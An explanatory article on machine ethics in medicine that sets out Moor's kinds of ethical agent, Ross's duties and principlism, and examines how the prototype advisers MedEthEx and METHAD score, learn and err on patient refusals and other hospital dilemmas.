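# Explicit ethical agents in practice: medical triage and care robots that encode ethical principles

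## What makes a machine an explicit ethical agent

An explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents ethical considerations, such as preventing harm or respecting a patient's wishes, and uses them to choose or recommend an action. The philosopher James Moor introduced the term in 2006. Since about then, researchers have built such machines for medicine and care, such as programs that advise clinicians, robots that remind old people to take their pills, and systems that rank casualties. Most are prototypes or simulations.

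Suppose a care robot brings a resident of a nursing home her evening medicine and reminds her to take it. She says no. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again later, or call a nurse. If it accepts, she may come to harm. If it keeps asking, it nags a grown woman about a decision that belongs to her, and if it calls the nurse it has reported on her. (Two American researchers, Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, later programmed a version of this dilemma into a real robot.)

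Human carers also have guidance on what to do when a resident refuses medicine. NICE, which issues guidance for health and social care in England, tells staff in *Managing medicines in care homes* to record what happened and why, and to inform the prescriber if the resident agrees. PrescQIPP, a British non-profit that advises on prescribing, suggests trying again after a short interval, as long as this respects the resident's right to refuse. For essential medicines, it advises staff to find out whether the resident has the capacity to decide and, if necessary, to hold a meeting about the resident's best interests. The robot's three options are therefore roughly the same as the carer's. But the guidance leaves carers to judge details such as how long to wait and how many times to come back, so a robot needs some internal way to settle them.

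### Moor's four kinds of agent

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines by how much ethics is involved in how they work. The lowest kind, an ethical-impact agent, simply has good or bad consequences for people through its actions. His example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and a watch that helps a patient get to the dialysis clinic would also qualify. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor cites the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot who is flying too close to the ground. The care-home equivalent is a pill dispenser with locked compartments and a fixed alarm. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A care robot is an explicit ethical agent if it compares the harm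 of a missed dose with the resident's right to decide. A full ethical agent, such as a nurse, can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will.

The dispenser's designers were thinking about ethics when they fitted a lock to stop a confused resident from taking two days' tablets at once and an alarm to remind a forgetful one. But the device itself runs on a clock and a latch, and nothing in it represents harm or a refusal. If the resident waves it away, the alarm sounds for a set number of minutes and stops, whether the tablet is a vitamin or a heart drug. The robot has one quantity for the harm that the missed dose will probably cause, another for how far each option overrides the resident's wishes, and a rule for comparing them. A different drug changes the first quantity and may therefore change what the robot does.

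Some cases fall between implicit and explicit agents. A manufacturer could program a machine to sound a longer alarm for heart drugs and call the nurse automatically. The manufacturer has then done the weighing, and the machine stores only the result. That still looks implicit, but with enough columns in the manufacturer's table, the machine begins to resemble the robot. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference may in some cases be "only a matter of degree".

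Others have tried to define explicit ethical agents more precisely, and their definitions differ widely. The roboticist Alan Winfield, in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), describes a simple robot that simulates each of its possible next actions, estimates the consequences, and picks one using hard-coded rules for minimising harm. It cannot justify its choice afterwards, and he calls it an "ethical zombie". He still counts it as an explicit ethical agent because it models consequences and applies ethical rules to them.

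Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, would not call a machine explicit just because it receives a table of numbers and computes the best total. They argue that such a machine is only doing arithmetic, as a pocket calculator does. They also object that Moor's distinction requires someone to inspect a machine's internal logic, which may be impossible in complex systems. They instead assess the machine from the outside, using two conditions. First, a theory of which actions are ethical must predict the machine's behaviour at least partly, and better than any rival theory. Second, it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose an action that the theory counts as ethical. Their example is a robotic floor cleaner near a toddler at the top of the stairs. The cleaner is an implicit agent if its maker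 can prove that it will never push the child, and an explicit one if the most anyone can say is that it reasons in a way that generally avoids such actions.

Many medical machines would count as implicit agents under that test, because their builders can list what the machines will do in every case they cover. The test makes sense for a court, which wants to know whether an accident was a product defect or a bad decision. It is less useful to a clinician who asks why a system chose to ask again rather than accept an answer. She needs to see the considerations the system weighed and the rule it applied, and in a small rule-based program she can. Moor's looser sense therefore works better for medicine, though even a modest machine can satisfy it. Moor had more ambitious machines in mind, and in 2009 he still described a sophisticated explicit ethical robot as futuristic.

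"Explicit" describes how the machine is built and does not imply that it is conscious or morally responsible. Moor compares it with a chess program, which has no awareness of the game and plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The comparison can be doubted because chess has an agreed goal and responding to a resident's refusal does not, but that difficulty concerns finding the right rule and has little to do with awareness. Moor allows these machines only causal responsibility, meaning that people can trace a bad result to the machine and repair it. Which person answers for the result is a separate question. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that anything short of a full ethical agent is not an agent at all. That dispute is about the word "agent" and does not change how the robot works.

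### Duties that other duties can outweigh

Much of the ethics encoded in these machines goes back to W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a British philosopher who thought that morality consists of several basic duties with no master principle above them. He called them prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) illustrates this with someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and on the way comes upon an accident whose victims she could help. Her promise is a reason to walk on, and the good she could do is a reason to stop. Her actual duty is the act that such considerations favour most on balance, which here is stopping. For Ross, a prima facie duty is a real consideration that still counts when it is outweighed, although the Latin phrase somewhat misleadingly suggests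 a duty that only seems to exist.

The weights also depend on more than the amount of benefit. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to Edward would bring Edward 100 units of good, while breaking it would bring James 101. He thinks one should keep the promise unless the difference is much larger, whereas a machine that only adds up benefits would break it.

Ross first listed seven duties and then folded two of them, justice and self-improvement, into beneficence. That left fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence. Medicine mostly uses a shorter list, from the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose approach goes by the name of principlism. It has four principles:

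- beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's welfare;
- non-maleficence, the duty not to harm the patient;
- respect for autonomy, the duty to honour the informed choices of a person able to make them;
- justice, the duty to distribute care and its burdens fairly.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) point out in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that the principle of autonomy is more recent than Ross's duties and reflects medicine's move away from paternalism. For a decision to be fully autonomous, they say, the patient must understand her situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. She must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or a lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or an irrational fear. The care robot therefore needs more information than a "no". A resident who refuses a tablet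 because she has decided that the dizziness is worse than the illness is exercising her autonomy, but one who refuses because she believes she took it an hour ago may not be.

Suppose the robot knows all this. Beneficence favours asking again, and so does non-maleficence if, as in the Andersons' systems, it includes preventing harm. Autonomy favours accepting. Neither Ross's theory nor principlism settles which duty should take priority. Ross held that not harming usually matters more than doing good, but he denied that there are general rules for comparing duties. He thought people must study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)", as quoted in Michigan Tech's *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory*. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* similarly instructs clinicians to determine which principle carries more weight in the particular case.

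Philosophers have criticized this for decades. John Rawls called a theory without such weights "half a conception". *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) attributes the problem to the lack of a theory of the good, which is needed to weigh the principles. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* examines a more radical thesis, that no set of rules can fully capture morality. If that thesis is right, it limits what any of these machines can do.

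A nurse can work without a procedure for weighing conflicting duties, and may even do better without one, since she is free to respond to the patient. But a program needs someone to supply a procedure before it can form a considered opinion. Anderson and colleagues add that the lack of a procedure harms people too, because anyone can rationalise a convenient choice by claiming that the duty behind it mattered most.

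A machine can avoid conflicts between principles by using only one. The same team tried this with a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each action and each person affected, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure, from 2 to −2, and its likelihood, as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two, adds up the products, and recommends the action with the highest total. In an invented example with the care robot, asking again mildly annoys the resident (−1 × 0.8) and may greatly relieve her anxious daughter (2 × 0.5), for a total of 0.2. Accepting the refusal mildly pleases the resident (1 × 0.8) and may greatly distress the daughter (−2 × 0.5), for a total of −0.2. The daughter's feelings thus lead the robot to ask again. The calculation counts the resident's feelings but not her right to refuse. The team gave up on the theory because it can permit violating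 one person's rights whenever that gives a higher total.

### Where the deciding rule comes from

A machine with several duties needs a decision principle, a rule that settles which action is preferable when duties conflict. Beauchamp, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, lists the usual ways people settle such conflicts: they appeal to a further principle, a procedure or an authority; they balance the principles against each other; or they specify the principles, making them more precise until they no longer conflict. Builders of machines have to choose among these methods in advance, and in practice their systems differ mainly in where the rule comes from.

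Experts can write the ethical principle a robot follows. For example, a nursing home's clinicians might decide that the robot should call a nurse when a resident refuses a drug on a list of essential medicines for the second time. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but it covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

A program can also learn the rule from cases. Anderson and colleagues collect dilemmas whose answers ethicists agree on, let a learning program extract a general rule from them, then test the rule on further cases and refine it. They acknowledge that the program can learn a rule only as far as the experts agree.

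Alternatively, the builders can measure how a particular person makes hard choices and have the machine copy those tendencies, so they can proceed without agreement. A robot that copies the head nurse will be as patient, or as quick to raise the alarm, as she is, but copying her doesn't show whether she is right.

Designers separately choose how far a machine may act on its rule. Some systems only recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. Others act under the supervision of someone who can stop or correct them, and a few designs act alone. Anderson and colleagues argue for starting with systems that only advise. Such a system can serve a small group of users in limited circumstances, the public will accept it more readily, the user can supply facts the machine cannot gather, and it can hand disputed cases back to a person. The care robot combines these approaches, giving reminders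 on its own but passing the decision to the nurse when it calls her.

A robot's competence to make a decision doesn't determine how much authority it should have over that decision. Moor observes that a robot might be perfectly able to choose a person's next meal, but she could still reasonably prefer to choose for herself. She could also reasonably prefer to make her own decisions about her tablets.

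### Why triage needs more than medical facts

Anderson and colleagues could leave the principle of justice out of the dilemma about refused medicine because it mainly concerns one patient. Justice matters again in triage, which means deciding whom to treat first, or at what level of care, when not everyone can get full care at once. Moor thought triage was a promising task for machines. He suggested that after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina, a robot might distribute help more competently and more fairly than the human relief effort did.

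But somebody has to tell the robot what "fairly" means. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and their chances of survival are known exactly. The first will certainly die without it and has a 30 per cent chance with it. The second has a 40 per cent chance without it and an 80 per cent chance with it. Giving it to the second patient saves more lives on average (0.8 against 0.7), but giving it to the first helps the person in greater need. Two doctors could accept all these figures and still disagree about who should get it. The Ethics Centre, an Australian non-profit, makes the same distinction between distributing care for the best outcome and distributing it by need. It says paramedics and emergency workers distribute care by need. It also reports a common criticism of Beauchamp and Childress, that their account of justice is too imprecise to tell people what to do.

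Triage involves a value judgement even when there is only one patient. If a caller describes chest pain and the chance of a real emergency is one in fifty, whether to send her to hospital depends on whether missing an emergency is bad enough, compared with causing a wasted trip, to justify sending her at those odds. Examining her can't determine how much worse it is.

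## MedEthEx: advice on a patient who refuses treatment

MedEthEx is a prototype program that advises clinicians on whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of a recommended treatment as final or try again to change the patient's mind. *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents the program as an implementation of Beauchamp and Childress's principles, of which it uses three: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The team chose medicine partly because biomedical ethicists agree with each other more than other applied ethicists do, and partly because clinicians usually have the facts they need to judge how strongly a duty applies.

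### Scoring the two options

The program needs three scores for each option, one per duty. Anderson and colleagues define them roughly as follows:

| Score | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This option will probably prevent severe harm | This option will probably improve quality of life significantly | The clinician complies and believes the refusal is fully autonomous |
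| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve quality of life somewhat | The clinician complies but believes the refusal is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither option is likely to improve quality of life | Not used |
| −1 | It will probably lead to some preventable harm | The other option would probably have improved quality of life somewhat | The clinician tries again to change the patient's mind |
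| −2 | It will probably lead to severe preventable harm | The other option would probably have improved quality of life significantly | Not used |

The autonomy scale omits 0 because a refusal of treatment always involves autonomy. It omits −2 because that value would mean forcing treatment on the patient, and the team holds that a competent adult should control what happens to his own body. The program therefore never compares forced treatment with other options. In Moor's terms, this protection is implicit because the designers provided it by excluding forced treatment from the options.

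One of the team's cases is a man who refuses an antibiotic. The drug is almost certain to cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him, but his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. With the duties in the order of the table, trying again scores (+2, +2, −1) and accepting scores (−2, −2, +2). The program then subtracts one set from the other to get the duty differentials, which measure how much better or worse one action satisfies each duty than the other action does. For accepting over trying again they are:

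- non-maleficence: −2 − 2 = −4
- beneficence: −2 − 2 = −4
- autonomy: 2 − (−1) = 3

Two duties thus favour trying again as strongly as the scale allows. The team's answer is still to accept the man's decision, because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

The scores for trying again look too high. A +2 on non-maleficence means that another conversation will probably prevent his death, but a man with long-standing religious objections will probably refuse again. An attempt to persuade him is scored as if it were the treatment itself. This makes no difference for this patient but could for others.

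### Learning a rule from four cases

The team trained the program on this case and three others. The differentials below are for the option the team approved, relative to the other option.

- A patient with a virus that must run its course refuses a drug that could only relieve some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The clinician should accept (0, −2, 2).
- A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The clinician should try again (2, 2, −2).
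- A patient with a large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. Rejection by other people has left him resigned to being an outcast, and his doctor thinks he is depressed. The clinician should try again (0, 4, −2).

The program learns from these cases by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. It looks for the least specific rule that covers every approved case and no rejected one. The rejected cases are the approved ones with the options swapped. For example, if accepting is better than trying again for the religious patient, the rule must not also rank trying again above accepting. The search begins with a rule so broad that it ranks any action above any other, and narrows it only as far as the examples require. The learned rule may therefore cover cases outside the training set.

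The resulting decision principle has four clauses. Action A is preferable to action B if at least one of them holds, where Δ means A's score minus B's:

1. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ 3
2. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
3. Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δbeneficence ≥ −4 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
4. Δnon-maleficence ≥ −4 and Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

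No differential can be lower than −4, so a lower bound of −4 excludes nothing, and the first clause depends only on autonomy. The antibiotic case (−4, −4, 3) satisfies the first clause. Swapping the options gives (4, 4, −3), which fails every clause because −3 is below the autonomy bound in all four. The program therefore recommends accepting the refusal.

The clinician should try again to change the patient's mind if the refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or violate beneficence severely. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal.

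A refusal is either fully autonomous or not, the harm from accepting it is none, some or severe, and the lost benefit is none, some or significant. That makes 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 possible cases. The advice is to accept in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous. In the other nine it is:

| | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Significant benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept | Try again |
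| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

### Why the team did not just add up the scores

The team had already built Jeremy, a utilitarian program that their project website, Machine Ethics, dates to 2004. They wanted a theory of right action to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought utilitarianism could meet the first three requirements but not the last, since one could construct a case in which it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, add that it ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. The team still used a utilitarian idea to score each duty, as the score is meant to reflect how intense the effect is, how long it lasts and how many people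 it affects.

Anderson and colleagues also rejected a less drastic alternative, multiplying each duty's value by a fixed weight and adding the results, as not expressive enough to capture how the duties relate. Two of their training cases show that no fixed positive weights can work. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting the refusal of the antibiotic requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. Trying again with the cancer patient requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and doubling both sides gives 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible for a positive *a*.

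But this result depends heavily on the scale. Complying with a fully autonomous refusal scores only one point more than complying with a doubtful one. If it scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all eighteen of the program's answers. So weighting could have worked, provided that the team had first acknowledged how much more full autonomy counts in their judgements than one extra point. (METHAD, a later adviser whose builders criticised rule learning, does use weighted principles.)

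### How much four cases can show

The learned rule gives the team's preferred answer in the fourteen cases it was not trained on. The team presents this as evidence that its method works and as support for Ross's view that violations of non-maleficence should carry more weight than violations of beneficence.

Most of the fourteen cases were easy, though. If a clinician should accept an autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, she should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles eight cases. Similar reasoning from the other training cases settles four more. Only the remaining two had no obvious answer. Both were doubtful refusals that would lead to harm but no loss in quality of life, and the program recommends trying again in each.

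The support for Ross rests on one of these two. A rival rule could treat harm and lost benefit as equally important and require the clinician to try again with a doubtful refusal whenever the two differentials add up to at least 4. It would fit all four training cases as well as the learned rule does. The two rules give different answers in only one of the eighteen cases, where accepting a doubtful refusal would lead to some harm and no lost benefit. The program reached Ross's answer in that case because its learning algorithm favours rules that restrict as few duties as possible, and the team agreed with the answer.

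*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a utilitarian reply to the Andersons, questions whether a machine built this way can be credited with discovering a principle. That caution is right, but writing down a rule that had been implicit in ethicists' judgements is still useful, because clinicians can read it and challenge it.

The rule also cannot safely be applied beyond its eighteen cases. If someone added forced treatment as a third option, with −2 for autonomy and one point more than trying again for each of the other duties, the rule would rank each of these two options above the other. Forcing would beat trying again under the third clause (1, 1, −1), and trying again would beat forcing under the second (−1, −1, 1). The team expected to revise clauses as new cases exposed mistakes, and called the scope of the second clause "somewhat speculative". They later reused the rule in a care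 robot and built a more general program, GenEth, for learning such principles.

MedEthEx's training labels, the answers that the program learns to reproduce, come from the work of two philosophers, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team describes as reflecting a general consensus. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to training a machine on intuitions at all. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details change people's intuitions, and argue that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. They admit in a footnote that their evidence on the second point is indirect, since the review they rely on compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and does not examine their intuitions. Still, MedEthEx's agreement with its ethicists can show only that it learned what they think. A team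 with a more paternalistic ethicist could have used the same method to learn a different rule and reported the same success.

### The judgement that has to come first

Before the program can give advice, the clinician must decide whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest part of the problem. Her answer changes the advice in seven of the nine combinations of harm and lost benefit, while whether the harm is moderate or severe never changes it.

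If the clinician thinks the man's decision to refuse the antibiotic is not quite fully autonomous, accepting it scores +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The differentials for trying again become (4, 4, −2), which satisfy the third clause, so MedEthEx now recommends trying again. The team considers a decision less autonomous if it is made under outside pressure or based on values that are likely to change over time. The clinician therefore has to judge whether the man's faith is his own and whether it will last. If she thinks he is making a terrible mistake, she may well be tempted to doubt that his faith is his own. MedEthEx leaves room for the rationalising that the team disliked in Ross's theory, since she can adjust the autonomy score until she gets the advice she wants.

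The clinician answers questions in an interface that draws on ethicists' knowledge of the dilemma and converts her answers into scores. The questions could remind a hurried doctor to check whether the patient is under pressure from relatives or has misunderstood the prognosis. But the doctor still has to find out the answers, and the program can't check them.

The autonomy scale is also crude. It gives the same −1 to every attempt to change the patient's mind, whether the doctor corrects a factual error or simply keeps pressing. So when the patient with the virus refuses the drug because of a false rumour, the program advises the doctor to accept his decision, which is odd because she could presumably just tell him that the rumour is false. Hooker and Kim propose an account of autonomy that handles this better. On their view, people act on plans with conditions attached, and interference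 violates autonomy only if it conflicts with the plan. If someone means to cross the road once no cars are coming, pulling her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed doesn't violate her autonomy. Likewise, correcting the rumour doesn't violate the autonomy of a patient who would take the drug if it were safe.

The scores also don't record how often the clinician has already asked. If she tries again and the patient refuses for the same reasons, the scores and the advice stay the same, so she has to decide for herself when to stop.

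These gaps matter less in an adviser than in a machine that acts alone, because the user can fill them. This was one of the team's reasons for starting with an adviser. An adviser also preserves the idea that only human beings are moral agents, since the clinician decides whether to follow the advice. Susan Leigh Anderson, in *Asimov’s “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, adds that the builders of an adviser do not have to judge the machine's own ethical status. Hooker and Kim object that a system trained on consensus cannot give guidance where ethicists disagree, and that a machine may face situations in which declining to choose is itself a choice. That is a serious problem for a robot, but a doctor who gets no advice from the system is no worse off than she was without it.

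It is harder to say whether she is better off with the advice. Anderson and colleagues compared the rule with ethicists' answers to described cases and reported no trial with clinicians or patients, so their results don't show whether two doctors using MedEthEx for the same patient would give the same answer about the patient's autonomy.

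## METHAD: advice on hospital dilemmas from weighted principles

METHAD is a prototype adviser that scores a proposed medical treatment from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly for). A team at the Technical University of Munich built it to handle a much wider range of dilemmas than MedEthEx could. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe training it on cases about pregnancy, consent by minors, advance directives, futile treatment, withdrawal of treatment and mental health. Hospitals usually refer such cases to a clinical ethics committee, a panel that advises staff on moral problems. Meier (2026) points out in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that these committees take a lot of work and can be slow to respond.

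The team chose principlism because the same few principles apply to every type of case and are easy to express as numbers. But they did not want to turn the principles into rules, as the Andersons had. Committees make judgments of degree, which don't fit rules that are either satisfied or not. Hospital cases also involve so many interacting factors that the list of rules would become long and convoluted. The team settled on a fuzzy cognitive map because they wanted a program that could weigh vague information and still let ethicists see what it was weighing.

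### How the map turns a case into a score

A fuzzy cognitive map is a network of factors that influence each other, with a number on each connection. METHAD's has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is an adult. Others stand for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, and one holds the recommendation. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if an increase in the first node raises the second and negative if it lowers it. The program works as follows:

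1. The user's answers set the values of the input nodes.
2. For every other node, the program multiplies the value of each node that influences it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results.
3. An S-shaped function converts each total into a value between 0 and 1, which keeps the nodes on a comparable scale.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new values until they settle, then reports the value of the recommendation node.

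Here is a much smaller map with invented weights, applied to the man who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds. Three inputs have the value 1: he has the capacity to decide, he is an adult, and the drug would very probably save him. The other nodes start at 0, and the S-shaped function is 1/(1 + e^−x).

- Autonomy receives 1.5 from capacity and 0.5 from adulthood. The total of 2 becomes 0.88.
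- Beneficence receives 2 from the expected benefit, which also becomes 0.88.
- The recommendation receives 0.88 × 2 from beneficence and 0.88 × (−3) from autonomy, which counts against treatment because he refuses. The total of −0.88 becomes 0.29.

The recommendation is 0.5 in the first round because autonomy and beneficence still have their starting values of 0. It falls to 0.29 in the second round and stays there. METHAD's own output for a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment also changes before it settles, rising sharply at first because of the medical benefit and then falling as the patient's capacity takes effect.

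People chose what each node represents, so ethicists could suggest which factors to include and which to connect, and they can check whether a learned weight has the sign they expect. This is harder with a deep neural network, whose internal units usually have no assigned meaning. But someone who sees from the weights that autonomy counts against treating the man still has to run the program to find out whether it outweighs the other factors. The team concede that METHAD is less transparent than a good discussion among skilled ethicists.

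### What the user has to enter

METHAD uses twenty inputs per case. After answering some general questions about the patient's health, the user estimates how much the treatment would improve life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. The user also enters what would probably happen without the treatment, because an extra month may matter much more to some patients than to others.

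Quality of life is hard to quantify. Clinicians can enter the result of an existing questionnaire, and the team let them choose which one because different questionnaires suit different illnesses. People who have never had a particular disability often underestimate how good life with it can be, which is one reason for the patient to help with the answers. Some treatments, such as dialysis, can prolong life but make it worse, so the patient also uses a slider to show how much she values length of life relative to its quality.

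The questions about non-maleficence follow the same pattern as those about beneficence. The user enters how much the treatment might shorten the patient's life or reduce its quality, how likely that is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

For autonomy, the main input is decisional capacity, the ability to communicate a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate the consequences and reason about the options. Doctors normally judge that a patient either has it or lacks it. METHAD adds two experimental levels in between, "moderately" and "marginally" capable, so that the preferences of patients such as those with dementia could still count to some degree. If capacity is impaired, the program uses any advance directive, a record of the patient's earlier wishes, and how well it fits the present decision. It then uses how well a surrogate, usually a relative, knows what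 the patient would have wanted. If nobody knows, the advice should depend only on beneficence and non-maleficence.

This order of priority is standard practice, but the map is supposed to learn much of it from examples. The team describe no hard rule that a valid and fully applicable directive must decide the case.

The team left out justice because the principle does not settle what is fair, and they found no consensus on the question. Britain's National Health Service, for example, gives great weight to cost-effectiveness, while American health care has traditionally left people to secure their own cover. Choosing any one view of fairness would have built a health policy into the program. METHAD therefore considers only the individual patient, and the user must decide whether a treatment costs too much.

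### Training on textbook cases

A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, set the map's weights. It starts with random sets of weights and runs each on the training cases. It then combines the sets whose scores come closest to the training labels to produce a new generation, with an occasional random change. It repeats this until performance reaches a chosen threshold or stops improving.

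The team based the labels on the decisions of ethics committees. They rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and public surveys because a survey cannot convey the detail of a hospital case. They took their cases from published collections to avoid copying the habits of one hospital. These collections often included a suggested solution, and where they did not, the team's own ethicists specified what a committee would most likely decide.

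Some labels are therefore the map designers' own predictions about committees. Accordingly, *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as a model that approximates the answers of "our team of medical ethicists".

The team also trained METHAD on variants of the cases that differed from the originals in only one value, such as the patient's capacity. These pairs help the algorithm learn which factors matter.

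### Three right answers in four

The database contained 69 cases. The team tested METHAD by three-fold cross-validation, training it on two thirds of the cases and testing it on the remaining third, three times with different splits. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to treat.

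METHAD agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of the training cases and 75 per cent of the unseen ones. Its scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 in training and 0.23 on unseen cases. Agreement on unseen cases varied widely with the type of dilemma, as Meier and colleagues report:

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
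| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The training figure means little because the algorithm had only 46 training cases (two thirds of 69), not counting variants. That is fewer than the number of weights it had to adjust, so it could fit many of the cases without learning anything general. The figure for unseen cases is more informative, but each test set had only about 23 cases, and METHAD got about six of them wrong. The mental health result is based on three cases and could easily have been different.

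It is also hard to judge the 75 per cent score because the team do not compare it with a simple alternative. If two thirds of the labels favoured treatment, for example, a program that always recommended treatment would score 67 per cent. The team also do not say whether they kept variants of the test cases out of the training cases. If they did not, METHAD may have been tested on cases very similar to those it was trained on, which could have raised its score.

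### The competent patient who refuses

METHAD initially did badly on the kind of case that MedEthEx was built for. When a fully competent patient refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion, METHAD's score for treating the patient anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the label. If the label was 0, METHAD still advised against treatment with an error of 0.3, but with an error of 0.6 it recommended treating the patient against their will.

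MedEthEx could not make this mistake, because forced treatment was not among its options. METHAD scores the treatment itself, so if a patient keeps refusing, a high score is advice to treat him against his will.

The error came from the training cases. In most of them, a treatment with large benefits and small risks was the right choice, and the patient usually wanted it too. Beneficence and autonomy therefore supported the same choice, and the cases gave the algorithm little information about which should prevail when they conflicted. If the weight from autonomy to the recommendation in the invented map is −1 instead of −3, the man's score rises from 0.29 to 0.71, and the advice changes from respecting his refusal to treating him.

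The team addressed the fault by adding variants in which autonomy decides the outcome. They say this alleviated the problem but give no before-and-after figures. Agreement on refusals was 92 per cent, the highest of any category. If the team measured this after adding the variants, it suggests that the change worked on cases like those in the collection.

A repair of this kind can cause new errors in similar cases. Suppose the man in the invented map has no decisional capacity, so that input is 0. With the original weight of −3, the map gives a score of 0.47 and advises against saving his life, although his refusal should now count for much less. A weight of −1 gives 0.76, which is the right result for him, but the same weight gives the wrong result for the competent patient. Some sets of weights work for both men. For example, raising the weight of capacity from 1.5 to 4 and setting the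 weight of autonomy to −2.5 gives 0.33 for the competent man and 0.55 for the other. A genetic algorithm can find such weights, but its training cases must include both kinds of patient, and somebody has to check the results for both afterwards.

The team also noticed this error because it concerned the most familiar textbook example. Nobody would have added cases to correct a mistake about a rarer combination, such as a marginally capable patient whose directive only half fits the decision. Since the repair only adjusts weights, it does not guarantee that a competent refusal will prevail whatever the other inputs are. One could test for that by keeping the competent refusal fixed and varying everything else. A simpler solution would be to program the right to refuse as a rule and use the map only for patients to whom the rule does not apply. Meier and colleagues note that the law protects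 this right, so there is little reason to make a machine learn it from examples.

### What the commentators objected to

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published the paper and a series of commentaries on it. Meier, Hein and colleagues list more than twenty responses on the project's website, *METHAD*.

The most fundamental objection is to the labels METHAD was trained on. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare METHAD with programs that detect lung cancer. Such a program can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans that they misread and that later evidence showed to be cancerous. Ethics has no comparable evidence to correct mistaken verdicts. If the only available answers come from committees, a program can at best imitate committees. This could still help when there is no time to convene one.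 But METHAD is a step further removed, because some of its labels are guesses at what a committee would decide.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also doubt that lessons from easy cases apply to hard ones. Most people agree that an unconscious adult should have a painful operation that will probably save his life. It is much less clear whether a child should have three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. A map trained to weigh pain against benefit in the first case will also produce a score for the second, but the trade-off may not be the same. METHAD's labels are least reliable for the hard cases, which are the ones where committees most need help.

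The same commentators see more promise in METHAD as an aid to explanation. People often cannot say exactly what produced a moral intuition. If a committee disagrees with METHAD because it thinks beneficence deserves more weight, it has to say so and can then give the patient that reason. METHAD doesn't have to be right to help in this way, but the committee needs time to look at the weights.

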